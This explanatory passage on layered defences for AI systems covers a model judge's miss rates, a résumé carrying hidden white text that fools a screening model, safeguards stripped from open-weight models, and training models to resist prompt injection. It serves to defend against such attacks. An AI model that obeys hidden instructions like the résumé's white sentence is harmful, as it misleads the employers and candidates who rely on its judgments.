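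If the firm uses a model as a judge, it has to decide who handles unclear cases. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of harmful actions if "send to a person for review" counted as a catch, and 9.8% if it didn't. The second figure applies to a firm with no reviewers. Yang also found that the provider had answered 50 of 112 batches with a different model version from the one he requested, so the firm should repeat its tests regularly.

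For the doctored résumé, the best second layer is probably the manager, who can read the few résumés that get a "yes" before inviting anyone. The white sentence that fools the model doesn't fool the manager, because it is invisible on the printed page, where the applicant has one year of experience.

With an open-weight release, anyone who wants to misuse the model can remove its safeguards. A removed layer has a miss rate of 100%, so multiplying by it leaves the combined miss rate unchanged. A guard classifier published with the model still protects the services that choose to run it. Against determined misuse, the main options left are filtering the pretraining data and not releasing the weights.

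People who run open-weight models have no reason to remove defences against prompt injection, because an attack would harm them. Developers should therefore train these models to resist injections before releasing them. Attackers can still practise attacks on the published weights, so anyone who builds an agent on such a model should also use code to limit what the agent can do.
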